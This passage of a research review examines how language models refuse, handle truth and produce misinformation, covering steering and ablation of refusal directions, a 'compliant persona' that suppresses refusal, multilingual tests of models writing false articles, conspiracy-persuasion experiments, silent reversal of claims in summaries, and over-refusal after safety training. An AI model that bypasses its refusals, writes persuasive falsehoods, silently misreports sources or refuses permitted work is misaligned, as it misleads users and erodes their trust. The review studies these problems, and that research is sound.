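Siu and colleagues also divided each method's benefit by its side effects. For hallucination, the best ratio was 1.7 in Llama and 1.2 in Qwen, compared with 7.7 and 9.4 for controlling whether the models answered harmful requests. In Gemma, four of the five methods had negative ratios for hallucination. These methods must have made hallucination worse, because the side-effect measure can't be negative, although Siu and colleagues interpret a negative ratio as more side effects than benefit. These results fit the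 earlier evidence that refusal is easier to steer than truth.

Suppressing refusal also affects truthfulness, though it doesn't make models less honest in every way. It affected scores on TruthfulQA, but in Llama and Qwen, one method of suppressing refusal made the models *less* likely to subtly alter a person's opinion when rewording it.

### Declining because the model doesn't know

If a user asks when the basketball player Wilson Brown was born, and no such player exists, a model can decline to answer or make up a date. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) calls declining in such cases knowledge refusal, in which the model cites a lack of information or access to it rather than a safety concern.

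They asked Gemma 2 models about players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find latents that distinguish the two groups, and scored each latent by

separation = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

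To find a latent for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types, so a latent that worked only for films would rank poorly. One of the best latents responded to known entities such as LeBron James and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown ones such as Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men".

Increasing the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Removing that latent's direction greatly reduced such refusals. Increasing the known-entity latent led the model to call Wilson Brown a professional baseball player and give him a birthday. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

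Part of the mechanism involves attention heads that normally retrieve facts about an entity from the tokens of its name. Increasing the unknown-entity latent reduces these heads' attention to the name, even when the model knows the entity, which makes the facts harder to retrieve.

The latents came from autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism. Pre-training seems to produce a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training teaches the model to decline to answer when that signal is strong.

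Safety refusal is different from refusing for lack of knowledge. A model should decline a request for a dangerous procedure even if it knows the procedure, and should answer a harmless question only if it knows enough. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, models with the safety direction removed still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests they couldn't properly fulfil, such as incomplete ones. Those requests differ somewhat from questions about unknown entities, so this is only indirect evidence that knowledge refusal is separate from safety refusal.

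Of the kinds of refusal covered here, knowledge refusal has the clearest link to accuracy. Increasing it can stop a model from inventing biographies. But a signal for unfamiliar names gives little protection against popular myths about subjects that any large model recognises, such as vaccines. Ferrando and colleagues also found a latent in a small Gemma chat model that seems to track uncertainty more generally. It separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable.

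### Does a change of character alter refusal?

Training on bad advice can give a model a broadly harmful character. If a model's character also controls its refusals, truthfulness and refusal could be linked through character without directly sharing a mechanism. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested a "compliant" persona in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found the persona's direction by contrasting activations under two sets of instructions, then steered the models towards it while giving them 313 harmful requests.

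| Llama-3.1-8B | Declined | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliant persona | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, random direction removed later | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

Qwen's refusals also fell, from 69.0% to 31.9%. More than half of the steered Llama's replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers (last column of the table), and these were typically incoherent or off topic. Counting only refusals would therefore have greatly overstated how compliant Llama had become.

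The persona and refusal directions were roughly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona doesn't simply cancel refusal. On their account, the model still internally identifies the request as one to refuse, but in later layers the persona keeps the refusal from reaching the output.

Their strongest evidence is the third row, but that result is close to guaranteed. If p is the persona direction scaled to length 1, adding αp to an activation x and then removing everything along p gives

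(x + αp) − ((x + αp)·p)p = x − (x·p)p

The strength α has disappeared, so the model is in the same state as if the researchers had only removed what was there before, without ever adding the persona, and refusal returns. Removal at an earlier layer has no effect because the persona hasn't been added yet. In Llama, removing the persona direction two layers after adding it restored refusals to 85.9%, but removing it four layers after restored them only to 49.8%, so the persona evidently has some of its effect in the layers between.

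A bigger problem is how Zhong and Li defined the persona. They used one set of instructions to answer fully without refusing and another to withhold information, deflect or refuse. The resulting direction is therefore partly about refusing, so it can't show that character in general controls refusal. The low cosine similarity doesn't rule out this problem, because two directions at right angles can both control refusal.

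The researchers also extracted directions for eight other traits, including hostile and nurturing, but used only the compliant persona in the safety experiments. Testing whether a hostile or careless persona refuses less often would give better evidence, because those traits aren't defined by refusal. The earlier work on emergent misalignment suggests that effects on truth and harm can differ, since the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o increased illegal advice without making the model less accurate.

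### What is shared and what is separate

Models can tell simple true statements from false ones before post-training, while safety refusal depends much more on post-training. Knowledge refusal, where a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, uses a signal from pre-training and a response learned in post-training. Truth and safety refusal rely on some of the same model components, including some attention heads, so developers can easily change both when they mean to change only one.

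Truthfulness is still confounded with willingness to give information. The compliant persona contrasts full answers with evasion. In experiments by Herbster and colleagues, honesty steering made a model disclose mistakes instead of deflecting. Truth steering may similarly make a model more likely to answer, whether or not the answer is true or safe. That would explain why refusals fall, but it is a conjecture.

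Researchers could test this by steering a model toward truthfulness, with and without the part of the steering direction that overlaps with refusal, and comparing both with steering in a random direction at the same strength. The test should include requests for false articles as well as ordinary questions. The safety benchmarks used so far count harmful answers, so they can't show whether a truth-steered model that stops refusing requests for false vaccine articles would write the falsehoods or correct them.

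## How evenly do current models refuse to produce misinformation?

Refusal rates for misinformation vary with the kind of harm, the country a false claim is about and the language of the request, and they differ widely between models. This suggests that models don't treat misinformation as one category of request to decline, because they should then decline it about equally often on every subject and in every language. They could still have a shared internal sense of what is false.

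A model asked to write a false article may write it, decline, or correct the claim. Researchers often combine two of these outcomes, and not always the same two, so their figures are hard to compare.

### Refusal rates by type of harm

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful requests in 14 categories to 16 models, counting the reasoning and standard modes of four models separately. Overall, 77% of replies didn't deliver what the user had asked for. The rates for five of the categories were:

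| Category | Average non-compliance | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| Hate | 78% | 65% | 91% |
| Elections | 73% | 50% | 100% |
| Defamation | 70% | 17% | 100% |
| Specialised advice | 47% | 20% | 80% |

None of the 14 categories covers false claims in general. Elections and defamation are the closest to misinformation, but a harmful request about an election needn't involve a false claim.

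Models also differ in how they treat these categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 92% of requests about violent crimes but 17% of those for defamation. GPT-4o, from 2024, declined half of the election requests, while the newer GPT-5 declined all of them. There were only 10 election requests and 13 for defamation, so a single reply can move a model's rate by 8 to 10 points. Some categories may also contain more blatant requests than others, which could explain part of the gap between them.

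The rates also exclude requests that a provider's filter blocked before the model replied, which made up 9.5% of those sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Non-compliance is also broader than refusal, since about 39% of non-compliant replies gave the user some substantive alternative. A model that corrected a false claim about voting would therefore count the same as one that only refused.

### False claims about different countries

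Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, tested requests for misinformation directly. They collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found to be false, turned them into 440 requests for articles, and translated each request into eight languages. They call the collection GlobalLies. Native speakers then marked each reply as having complied or refused. Averaging the published rates over the eight regions gives:

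| Language of request | Llama-3.3-70B complied | GPT-4o complied |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 86% |
| French | 79% | 94% |
| Turkish | 87% | 84% |
| Urdu | 92% | 97% |
| Igbo | 94% | 64% |
| Nepali | 99% | 91% |

Both models wrote most of the false articles in every language. Khan and colleagues say compliance was consistently lowest in English, but GPT-4o complied much less in Igbo, perhaps because it is less capable in that language and declines when uncertain. They found no significant link between compliance and each language's share of a large web collection, though eight languages are too few to rule one out. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more.

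These results are less useful for comparing regions because each region had its own false claims. For a fairer comparison, the researchers replaced the names in the claims with blanks, as in "the HPV vaccine developed in [country] causes infertility", and filled them in for countries around the world. They collected nearly 670,000 replies from Llama-3.3-70B and used the same model to judge whether each reply complied. The model's judgments had matched human ones about 90% of the time.

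In English, the model complied with about 66% of requests concerning the United States or the United Kingdom, compared with 82% for Yemen and 83% for Eswatini. Compliance tended to be higher for countries that score lower on the United Nations' Human Development Index. The correlation was −0.36, so the index accounts for only about 13% of the variation between countries.

Part of the difference may arise because the model has probably read far less about Eswatini than about Britain, so it knows less that would contradict a false story. Some claims are also more plausible in some places than others. For example, one template reports two cases of Marburg virus, which occurs mainly in Africa. The researchers checked a sample of 50 filled-in claims and found only two that might be true, but a false claim can still be believable.

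Classifiers that screen requests for safety are uneven too. Llama Guard 3 flagged 43% of the English requests and 50% of the Urdu ones, but only 9% of those in Igbo. Earlier versions flagged at most about 10% in any language. Khan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a new category for defamation. A false claim about falling employment under President Biden doesn't defame a specific person or clearly fit any other category. Llama Guard 3 uses the same 14 categories as the 200 harmful requests, so a model could consistently refuse requests in all 14 and still write an article making that claim.

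The researchers also tried searching the web first and letting the model write only if reliable sources supported the claim. This cut false articles by up to 53%, but the model also wrote far fewer accurate ones. The check was right 80% of the time for claims about the United States in English, but only 44% of the time for claims about Cameroon in Turkish.

Whether a false claim flatters or attacks its subject may also matter. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) assigned GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model an opinion of a world leader, from very unfavourable to very favourable, and asked how far they agreed with false claims about that leader. The more favourable the opinion, the more both models agreed with flattering claims, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The assigned opinion had much less effect on GPT-4o's agreement with damaging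 claims, and almost no effect on DeepSeek's agreement with damaging claims about Xi Jinping or Emmanuel Macron.

Chang and colleagues suggest that safeguards, such as those against toxic content, hold back the damaging claims. But they used only one flattering and one damaging claim per leader, so the wording of those claims could also explain the result. A model with an assigned opinion may also be playing a role. The experiment measured agreement, so it doesn't show which claims the models would have refused to write about.

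### Arguing for conspiracy theories

GlobalLies doesn't measure how false content affects the people who read it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

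The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had further trained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. The third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared four newer models that had their ordinary safeguards but were told they could invent evidence. The table gives results for every model except GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently.

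| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Belief after arguments for | Belief after arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it, and its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Participants in the first two experiments also rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

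The accuracy instruction reduced the increase in belief by roughly two thirds. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of conversations, it didn't argue for the theory. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14 points. Where it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as without the instruction. Its arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as effective as before.

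But some of the effect remained, because a model can mislead people with true statements. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about 5 points with the instruction and 11 without it. An instruction to keep each statement accurate doesn't stop the model from leaving out context or placing true facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion, much as social media users did with the figure on vaccinated deaths.

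GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't promote the conspiracy theories, even without an instruction to be accurate. When told to promote one, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, declined in 15.6% and complied in 21.4%. Participants' belief fell by an average of 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. Because GPT-5.2 complied about one time in five and usually corrected the theory instead of refusing, Costello and colleagues are a little generous in describing it as almost entirely refusing to promote conspiracy theories. The result still shows that a capable model can resist such requests on a wide range of theories, though the experiment can't show which part of its training is responsible.

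The harm was also reversible in the short term. After a second conversation correcting the false claims, participants in the first two experiments believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a practice social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that proportion by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and no increase was statistically significant. All the participants started out unsure, so the results may not apply to committed believers or sceptics.

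### Chatbots answering questions about the news

People also come across false claims and ask chatbots about them, and auditors have tested how often the chatbots correct those claims.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted since December 2025. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot rejected that premise. Across the questions, chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time on average.

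Summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's corrected most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's left most uncorrected. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. NPR asked only in English, so the test doesn't show whether chatbots do as well in other languages.

A separate audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. It covered only 10 claims, so a few difficult ones could change the rate considerably.

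How an audit scores refusals can change its conclusion. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. But according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero over the same period. The rest of the replies should be corrections, and their share rose as well:

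| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Failure rate if declining is acceptable | 18% | 35% |
| Failure rate if declining is a failure | 49% | 35% |

Whether chatbots got much worse or clearly better depends on whether non-responses count as failures. NewsGuard's audits have been presented both ways. NewsGuard (2025) counted non-responses as failures in its June 2025 report, giving a failure rate of 40%, although only 28% of replies contained false information. For an earlier audit, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* grouped 144 refusals with 245 corrections as replies without misinformation.

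Answering every question could account for about 8 points of the 17-point increase. Of every 100 questions in 2024, chatbots declined 31 and repeated false claims in 18 of the 69 they answered, or 26%. If they had answered the other 31 equally well, the overall rate would have been 26% instead of 18%. The effect may be larger, since the questions they declined were probably harder than average. The Decoder also points to web search, which gave chatbots access to unreliable sites, and the claims in the two audits may have differed in difficulty.

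### Recognising a falsehood and declining to write it

Uneven refusal doesn't show that models lack a shared sense of falsehood, because a model can recognise a claim as false and write it anyway. If a model declines only claims it recognises as false, then

refusal rate = (share of claims it recognises as false) × (share of those it declines)

In English, Llama-3.3-70B declined about 34% of requests for false articles about the United States and 17% of those about Eswatini. These rates don't show whether the model is worse at recognising false claims about Eswatini or less willing to decline the ones it recognises. It might recognise 68% of the false claims about the United States and 34% of those about Eswatini, and decline half of the recognised claims for each country. The refusal rates would be the same if it recognised 68% for both countries, but declined half of the recognised claims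 about the United States and a quarter of those about Eswatini.

The conspiracy experiments give better evidence that willingness matters. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 could argue effectively against the kinds of theory they promoted on request, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they complied. GPT-4o made far fewer false claims once the researchers told it to be accurate, so it must have been able to tell many false claims from true ones, whatever the theory, but it didn't use that ability to decline the requests.

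Uneven refusal is unsurprising, since a model trained to refuse particular harms or topics can learn to decline to write false claims about voting without learning to do the same for employment. It could still internally represent both kinds of claim as false in the same way.

A model that recognised false claims separately for each subject could behave in the same way, so none of this proves that models have a shared sense of falsehood. Researchers could at least separate what a model knows from what it is willing to write by first asking it neutrally about each claim, as the MASK benchmark does, and then calculating refusal rates only for the claims it calls false. If the gap in refusal rates between the United States and Eswatini disappeared, that would mean the model applies the same standard to both countries but knows less about one of them.

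## What reduces false content across many subjects, and at what cost?

Telling a model to use only accurate arguments and steering it towards honesty, both described earlier, reduce false content even on subjects they weren't designed for. Developers can also train a model on corrected falsehoods or put a warning in its prompt. There is weaker evidence that these two methods work on new subjects, and both can make a model reject true material or turn down useful work.

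### Training on corrected falsehoods

According to inoculation theory in psychology, people resist a misleading argument better if they have already seen a weakened version of it. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models under the name "model immunisation". Developers fine-tune a model on ordinary truthful data plus a small share of false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction.

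Raza and colleagues say that the false claims must cover many subjects, because a set of only health claims "will not immunize against political falsehoods". They give no evidence for this design rule, and one of their own experiments is evidence against it.

Their main experiment used 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, collected from fact-checkers. They mixed these with 30,609 question-and-answer pairs from a reading-comprehension dataset, so false claims made up 5% of the examples. They fine-tuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights and tested them on 200 false claims left out of training. On average, the models rejected 45.8% of these claims before fine-tuning and 76.0% after. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and their MMLU scores fell by only half a point.

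The researchers then trained a model on health claims alone:

| Subject of the test claims | False claims rejected |
|---|---|
| Health | 84.2% |
| Science | 68.5% |
| Politics | 61.8% |

Training on health therefore seems to give some protection on politics. It's hard to say how much, because Raza and colleagues don't report which model they used or how many claims on each subject it rejected before training. The four untrained models rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of the mixed test claims. If the starting rate was in that range for every subject, the gain on politics was a third to a half of the gain on health. But if the model already rejected 60% of political claims, the gain on politics was almost zero.

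More seriously, the rejection test contains no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. In the training data, the false examples were claims and the true examples were questions about a passage, so a model could learn to reject anything presented as a claim. It would then reject claims about politics as readily as claims about health, without any general concept of falsehood. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, but they didn't measure over-refusal.

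They did measure what happens with more false claims in the training data, using Mistral-7B:

| Share of false claims in training | False claims rejected | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Going from 10% to 20% raises rejection by 1.5 points but lowers the exam score by 1.9 points, so there is little reason to go beyond 10%.

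### Warnings written for another subject

Developers can also try inoculation without training, by putting a message in the prompt. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote messages with three parts: a warning that misleading claims may appear, a weakened example of one, and an explanation of what is wrong with it. They built messages from examples on one of five topics, including elections, health and education, and tested them on another. Three models rated the credibility of items from 1 to 7. Messages from a different topic were not consistently less effective than messages from the same topic, and education examples sometimes worked as well for health items as health examples did.

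This mostly shows that the messages had little topic-specific benefit to lose, so it is only weak evidence against the rule that Raza and colleagues propose. A bare warning with no example usually did at least as well as the full messages. The full messages made Llama-3.1-8B rate the misleading items about a quarter of a point *more* credible.

Most of the "misleading" items weren't false, either. Kanaan and colleagues asked language models to write misleading stories and kept the ones that a judge model rated believable and likely to spread. Two annotators checked 150 of these and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, eight as misleading and none as verifiably false. The off-topic result is therefore weak evidence on whether resistance to falsehoods carries over between subjects.

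Lower credibility ratings can also reflect general suspicion. In Gemma-2-27B, adding examples from the generated stories to a warning lowered the ratings of misleading items by 0.24 points and those of genuine items by 0.36. The AUROC for telling the two apart fell from 0.755 to 0.683, whereas a warning without examples raised it to 0.816. Immunised models' rejection rates for false claims also need to be compared with their rejection rates for true claims.

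### Training models not to act on false notices

In separate experiments, Kanaan and colleagues found that models' behaviour often didn't match their ratings. They wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations, with instructions such as paying a fee, giving a password or going to a different place. Five models rated each notice, and then a user asked them to carry out the instruction with simulated tools. The models did so for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower, depending on the model.

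A short warning about fraud reduced these harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models. In Gemini-3.6-Flash, the rate fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests the model completed also fell, from 89% to 48%.

The researchers then trained two small models to decline such requests. The training set had 249 generated false notices, each with a reply declining to act, and 249 genuine notices, each with the correct action. They trained a control group of models only on genuine notices. The test used 204 real attacks, adapted from scam text messages and claims in fact-checking archives, and 203 genuine requests.

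| Model and test | Harmful actions, untrained | Harmful actions, trained on genuine notices only | Harmful actions, trained on both | Genuine requests completed, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rates the message first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rates the message first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 83.9% |
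| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.0% |

Training on generated notices also protected the models against real attacks, but much less when they didn't have to rate the message first. Without the rating, Llama's results varied so much between three training runs that its improvement over the control group may be due to chance. In the control group, ordinary training to carry out harmless requests made both models more willing to carry out harmful ones.

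The training notices already covered finance, health, education, elections and public services, so this wasn't a test of transfer between subjects. The models also had no way of knowing whether a fictional university had closed, so they may not have learned to recognise falsehood. In the training example that Kanaan and colleagues print, a model could tell the notices apart by their urgency, because the false one sets a 5 p.m. deadline that day for a form, while the genuine one advertises a volunteer fair.

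In training, every refusal also ended with the same stock sentence. Kim and Kim found that stock refusals make models decline more harmless requests, which might help explain why Gemma completed only 83.9% of the genuine requests when it rated them first.

### Summaries that alter the source

A model that avoids false statements can also misreport what somebody else said. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the finding of a large study. The two documents in a pair are the same except for the claim, which fits what models generally represent as true in one and conflicts with it in the other. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim as written, with or without a separate note of disagreement. For each model, the researchers calculated

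faithfulness gap = (% faithful when the model agrees) − (% faithful when it disagrees)

All 22 models and training checkpoints had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models generally had larger ones, such as 26.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 7.2 for the 8-billion version. The gap also depended on the kind of claim:

| Model | Health, science and social bias | Wrong facts and mathematics | Contested politics, history and science |
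|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0 | 32.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5 | 13.7 | 0.3 |

These models altered claims they disagreed with in mathematics as well as health, and treated both sides of contested questions alike. This is some evidence that they react to apparent falsehood in general, but the reaction varied widely by subject. Claude faithfully summarised 87.5% of the false documents about health and science, and only 25.2% of those making prejudiced claims about groups of people. It often declined to summarise the prejudiced documents, so much of the gap has to do with offensiveness.

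Post-training makes the problem worse. Before preference training, Tulu-3-70B silently reversed 6.2% of the false or prejudiced documents in the first category; afterward, it reversed 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues post-trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without safety data. Leaving the safety data out narrowed the gap in that category only from 40.4 to 32.9 points, so safety data can't be the only cause. It also cut the model's score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4.

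The researchers also asked seven models to summarise 328 real health-misinformation posts from Reddit. Between 37.2% and 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful, depending on the model. Silent reversal almost disappeared, with two cases in 4,592 replies. That total includes a second round in which the models reasoned first. The most common fault was hedging, such as writing that a post "claims" something it had stated as fact.

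Zahraei and colleagues call these rates a lower bound on how often disagreement makes models unfaithful. The rates seem more like an upper bound, because the study had no matching true posts, and models may hedge when summarising any informal post. Many editors would also prefer the word "claims" in a summary of an unsupported post. The Reddit results are therefore less alarming than those from the official-looking documents, where a model could reverse a claim without any sign that it had done so.

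### A journalist asks for a summary

Suppose a journalist is writing about a group that opposes vaccination. She gives a model the group's press release, which says a large study has proved that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, and asks for an accurate one-sentence summary. The model could reply in three ways:

| Reply | What she learns about the press release | What she learns about the vaccine |
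|---|---|---|
| "I can't summarise this." | Nothing | Nothing |
| "A large study found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism." | Something false | Something true |
| "The release says a large study proved that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Note: this contradicts the scientific evidence." | Something true | Something true |

The refusal wastes her time, but she knows she has to read the release herself. The silent correction gives her no reason to check, so she might report that the group now accepts the vaccine is safe. The model has avoided a false statement about vaccines but produced misinformation about the group, and it has also lied if it presents the corrected claim as the group's own.

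The summary with a note helps her most, but a simple count of false statements could rank it last, because a faithful summary has to repeat a false claim about vaccines and the refusal and the silent correction contain none. A useful measure for this task has to check the summary against the document and the note against the evidence.

### Making summaries faithful

Telling the model to report only what the document says usually helps. With this instruction, the share of GPT-4o's summaries that were faithful to documents it disagreed with rose from 78.6% to 96.1%. It still made some serious errors. For example, when a document said that nuclear radiation always kills immediately at any dose, GPT-4o wrote that a study had refuted the idea.

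The instruction made five of 15 models less faithful overall. In Gemma-3-12B, the share of faithful summaries of prejudiced documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Many of its faithful summaries had included a note like the one in the journalist's third reply, and the prompt prohibited adding any knowledge, opinion or judgement. Asking for a faithful summary and allowing a separate note would probably be better.

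Training can help too. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the preference training of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, this time treating faithful summaries as the better replies. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, but they didn't test whether the model became less safe or less capable. Immunisation might widen the gap, because it penalises a model for reproducing a false claim and rewards it for correcting the claim or declining, but Raza and colleagues didn't test their models on summaries.

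Steering had a similar benefit in Gemma-3-27B. The researchers compared the model's activations on 82 pairs of documents, each with one version the model agreed with and one it disagreed with. Most of the difference lay along one direction. When they steered with the corresponding direction at a nearby layer, the model summarized 93 of 100 documents faithfully, up from 76.

They advise against treating this direction as a "clean control knob", because the benefit collapsed at about twice the best strength. The direction also doesn't seem to represent faithfulness. In a late layer, one end was associated with words such as "according" and the other with words such as "despite" and "unfortunately", so the direction may control whether the model reports a source or distances itself from it.

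The method also resembles the usual way of finding a truth direction, because the two documents in a pair differ only in their claim. Steering might work by making the model treat the false claim more like a true one. If so, a steered model could also be worse at telling a user that the claim is false. To test that, researchers would need to ask the steered model directly whether the claims in the documents are true.

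### The same methods in a censor's hands

Even a method that worked perfectly could be used to suppress the wrong things. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that whoever controls the training or the deployed system, not the safety method, determines what counts as harmful, so better methods for suppressing dangerous content are also better methods of censorship. In *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a statement from the researchers' university, LMU Munich, Hackemann says that the tools that make AI safe can also "turn it into a censor".

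Ball and Hackemann support this with cases from each stage of a model's development:

| Stage | Safety use | Political use |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Removing unsafe web pages | Chinese companies remove text containing politically sensitive keywords |
| Post-training | Teaching the model to decline dangerous requests | China's internet regulator reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
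| Running the model | Blocking harmful answers | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

Private companies can do the same. Ball and Hackemann point to Grok, whose answers moved towards Elon Musk's political views, apparently after changes to its hidden instructions. They count suppression as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors against users' interests. They want alignment research to continue, since unsafe models can also do serious harm, but call for outside audits, tests for censorship and competition between models.

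Ball and Hackemann also consider the objection that they exaggerate the risk, because governments can censor AI without alignment methods, for example by banning models, and courts in democracies can limit abuse. They answer that legal protection depends on a strong rule of law and on a state's ability to check what models do.

Some methods are more useful to a censor than others. A censor needs to suppress true statements as well as false ones, and topic refusals already do that without needing to detect falsehood. Honesty steering could work against censorship by getting a model to disclose what its developers trained it to withhold.

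This reply doesn't cover immunisation, which relies on a list of claims that developers label as false. A government could add an accurate account of a massacre to the list and train the model in the same way. Honesty methods are vulnerable too, because training on synthetic documents can change what a model represents as true. An honest model would then repeat the government's version as true. The argument is therefore strongest against methods that rely on an outside list of falsehoods, and against any developer who can also change what the model has learned.

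### Who decides what is false?

Raza and colleagues would restrict immunisation to claims discredited by broad consensus, and have people review contested ones more closely. They would also record who checked each claim and how the developers used it. These rules would prevent some abuse, but they wouldn't cover new rumours until experts agree, and they don't specify whose consensus counts.

A correct label can also become wrong. At the start of 2021, hardly any American adults had been vaccinated against COVID-19, so a claim that most adults dying of it were vaccinated would have been false. By April 2022 the claim was true, but a model trained in 2021 to reject it might still have been rejecting it.

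Raza and colleagues propose "booster" training on new false claims, but developers would also have to withdraw old labels and check that the model had updated. Correct answers to direct questions wouldn't be enough to show this, since Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models named the right capitals but still made wrong decisions that depended on them.

Ball and Hackemann doubt that any one authority can settle such questions, because there will "never be a single truth" about what neutrality means in practice. They would rather have several models compete, as newspapers do. That would help users who can compare answers, but the models may share the same gaps. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that Western models censor some answers in Simplified Chinese, because government control has shaped the Chinese text available for training.

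A model can often avoid giving a verdict on a contested claim by saying who made it, when, and on what evidence. Models already do part of this fairly well. In experiments by Zahraei and colleagues, when models were asked for a summary without reasoning first, every model faithfully summarised at least 86.6% of the documents making contested claims.

Greater suspicion could undermine that ability. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to reason before summarising, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the documents whose claims it should have agreed with. It often treated a document as a parody or a thought experiment, even when the claim was correct but surprising. A model like that could misreport new evidence when people need to learn that the old answer was wrong.
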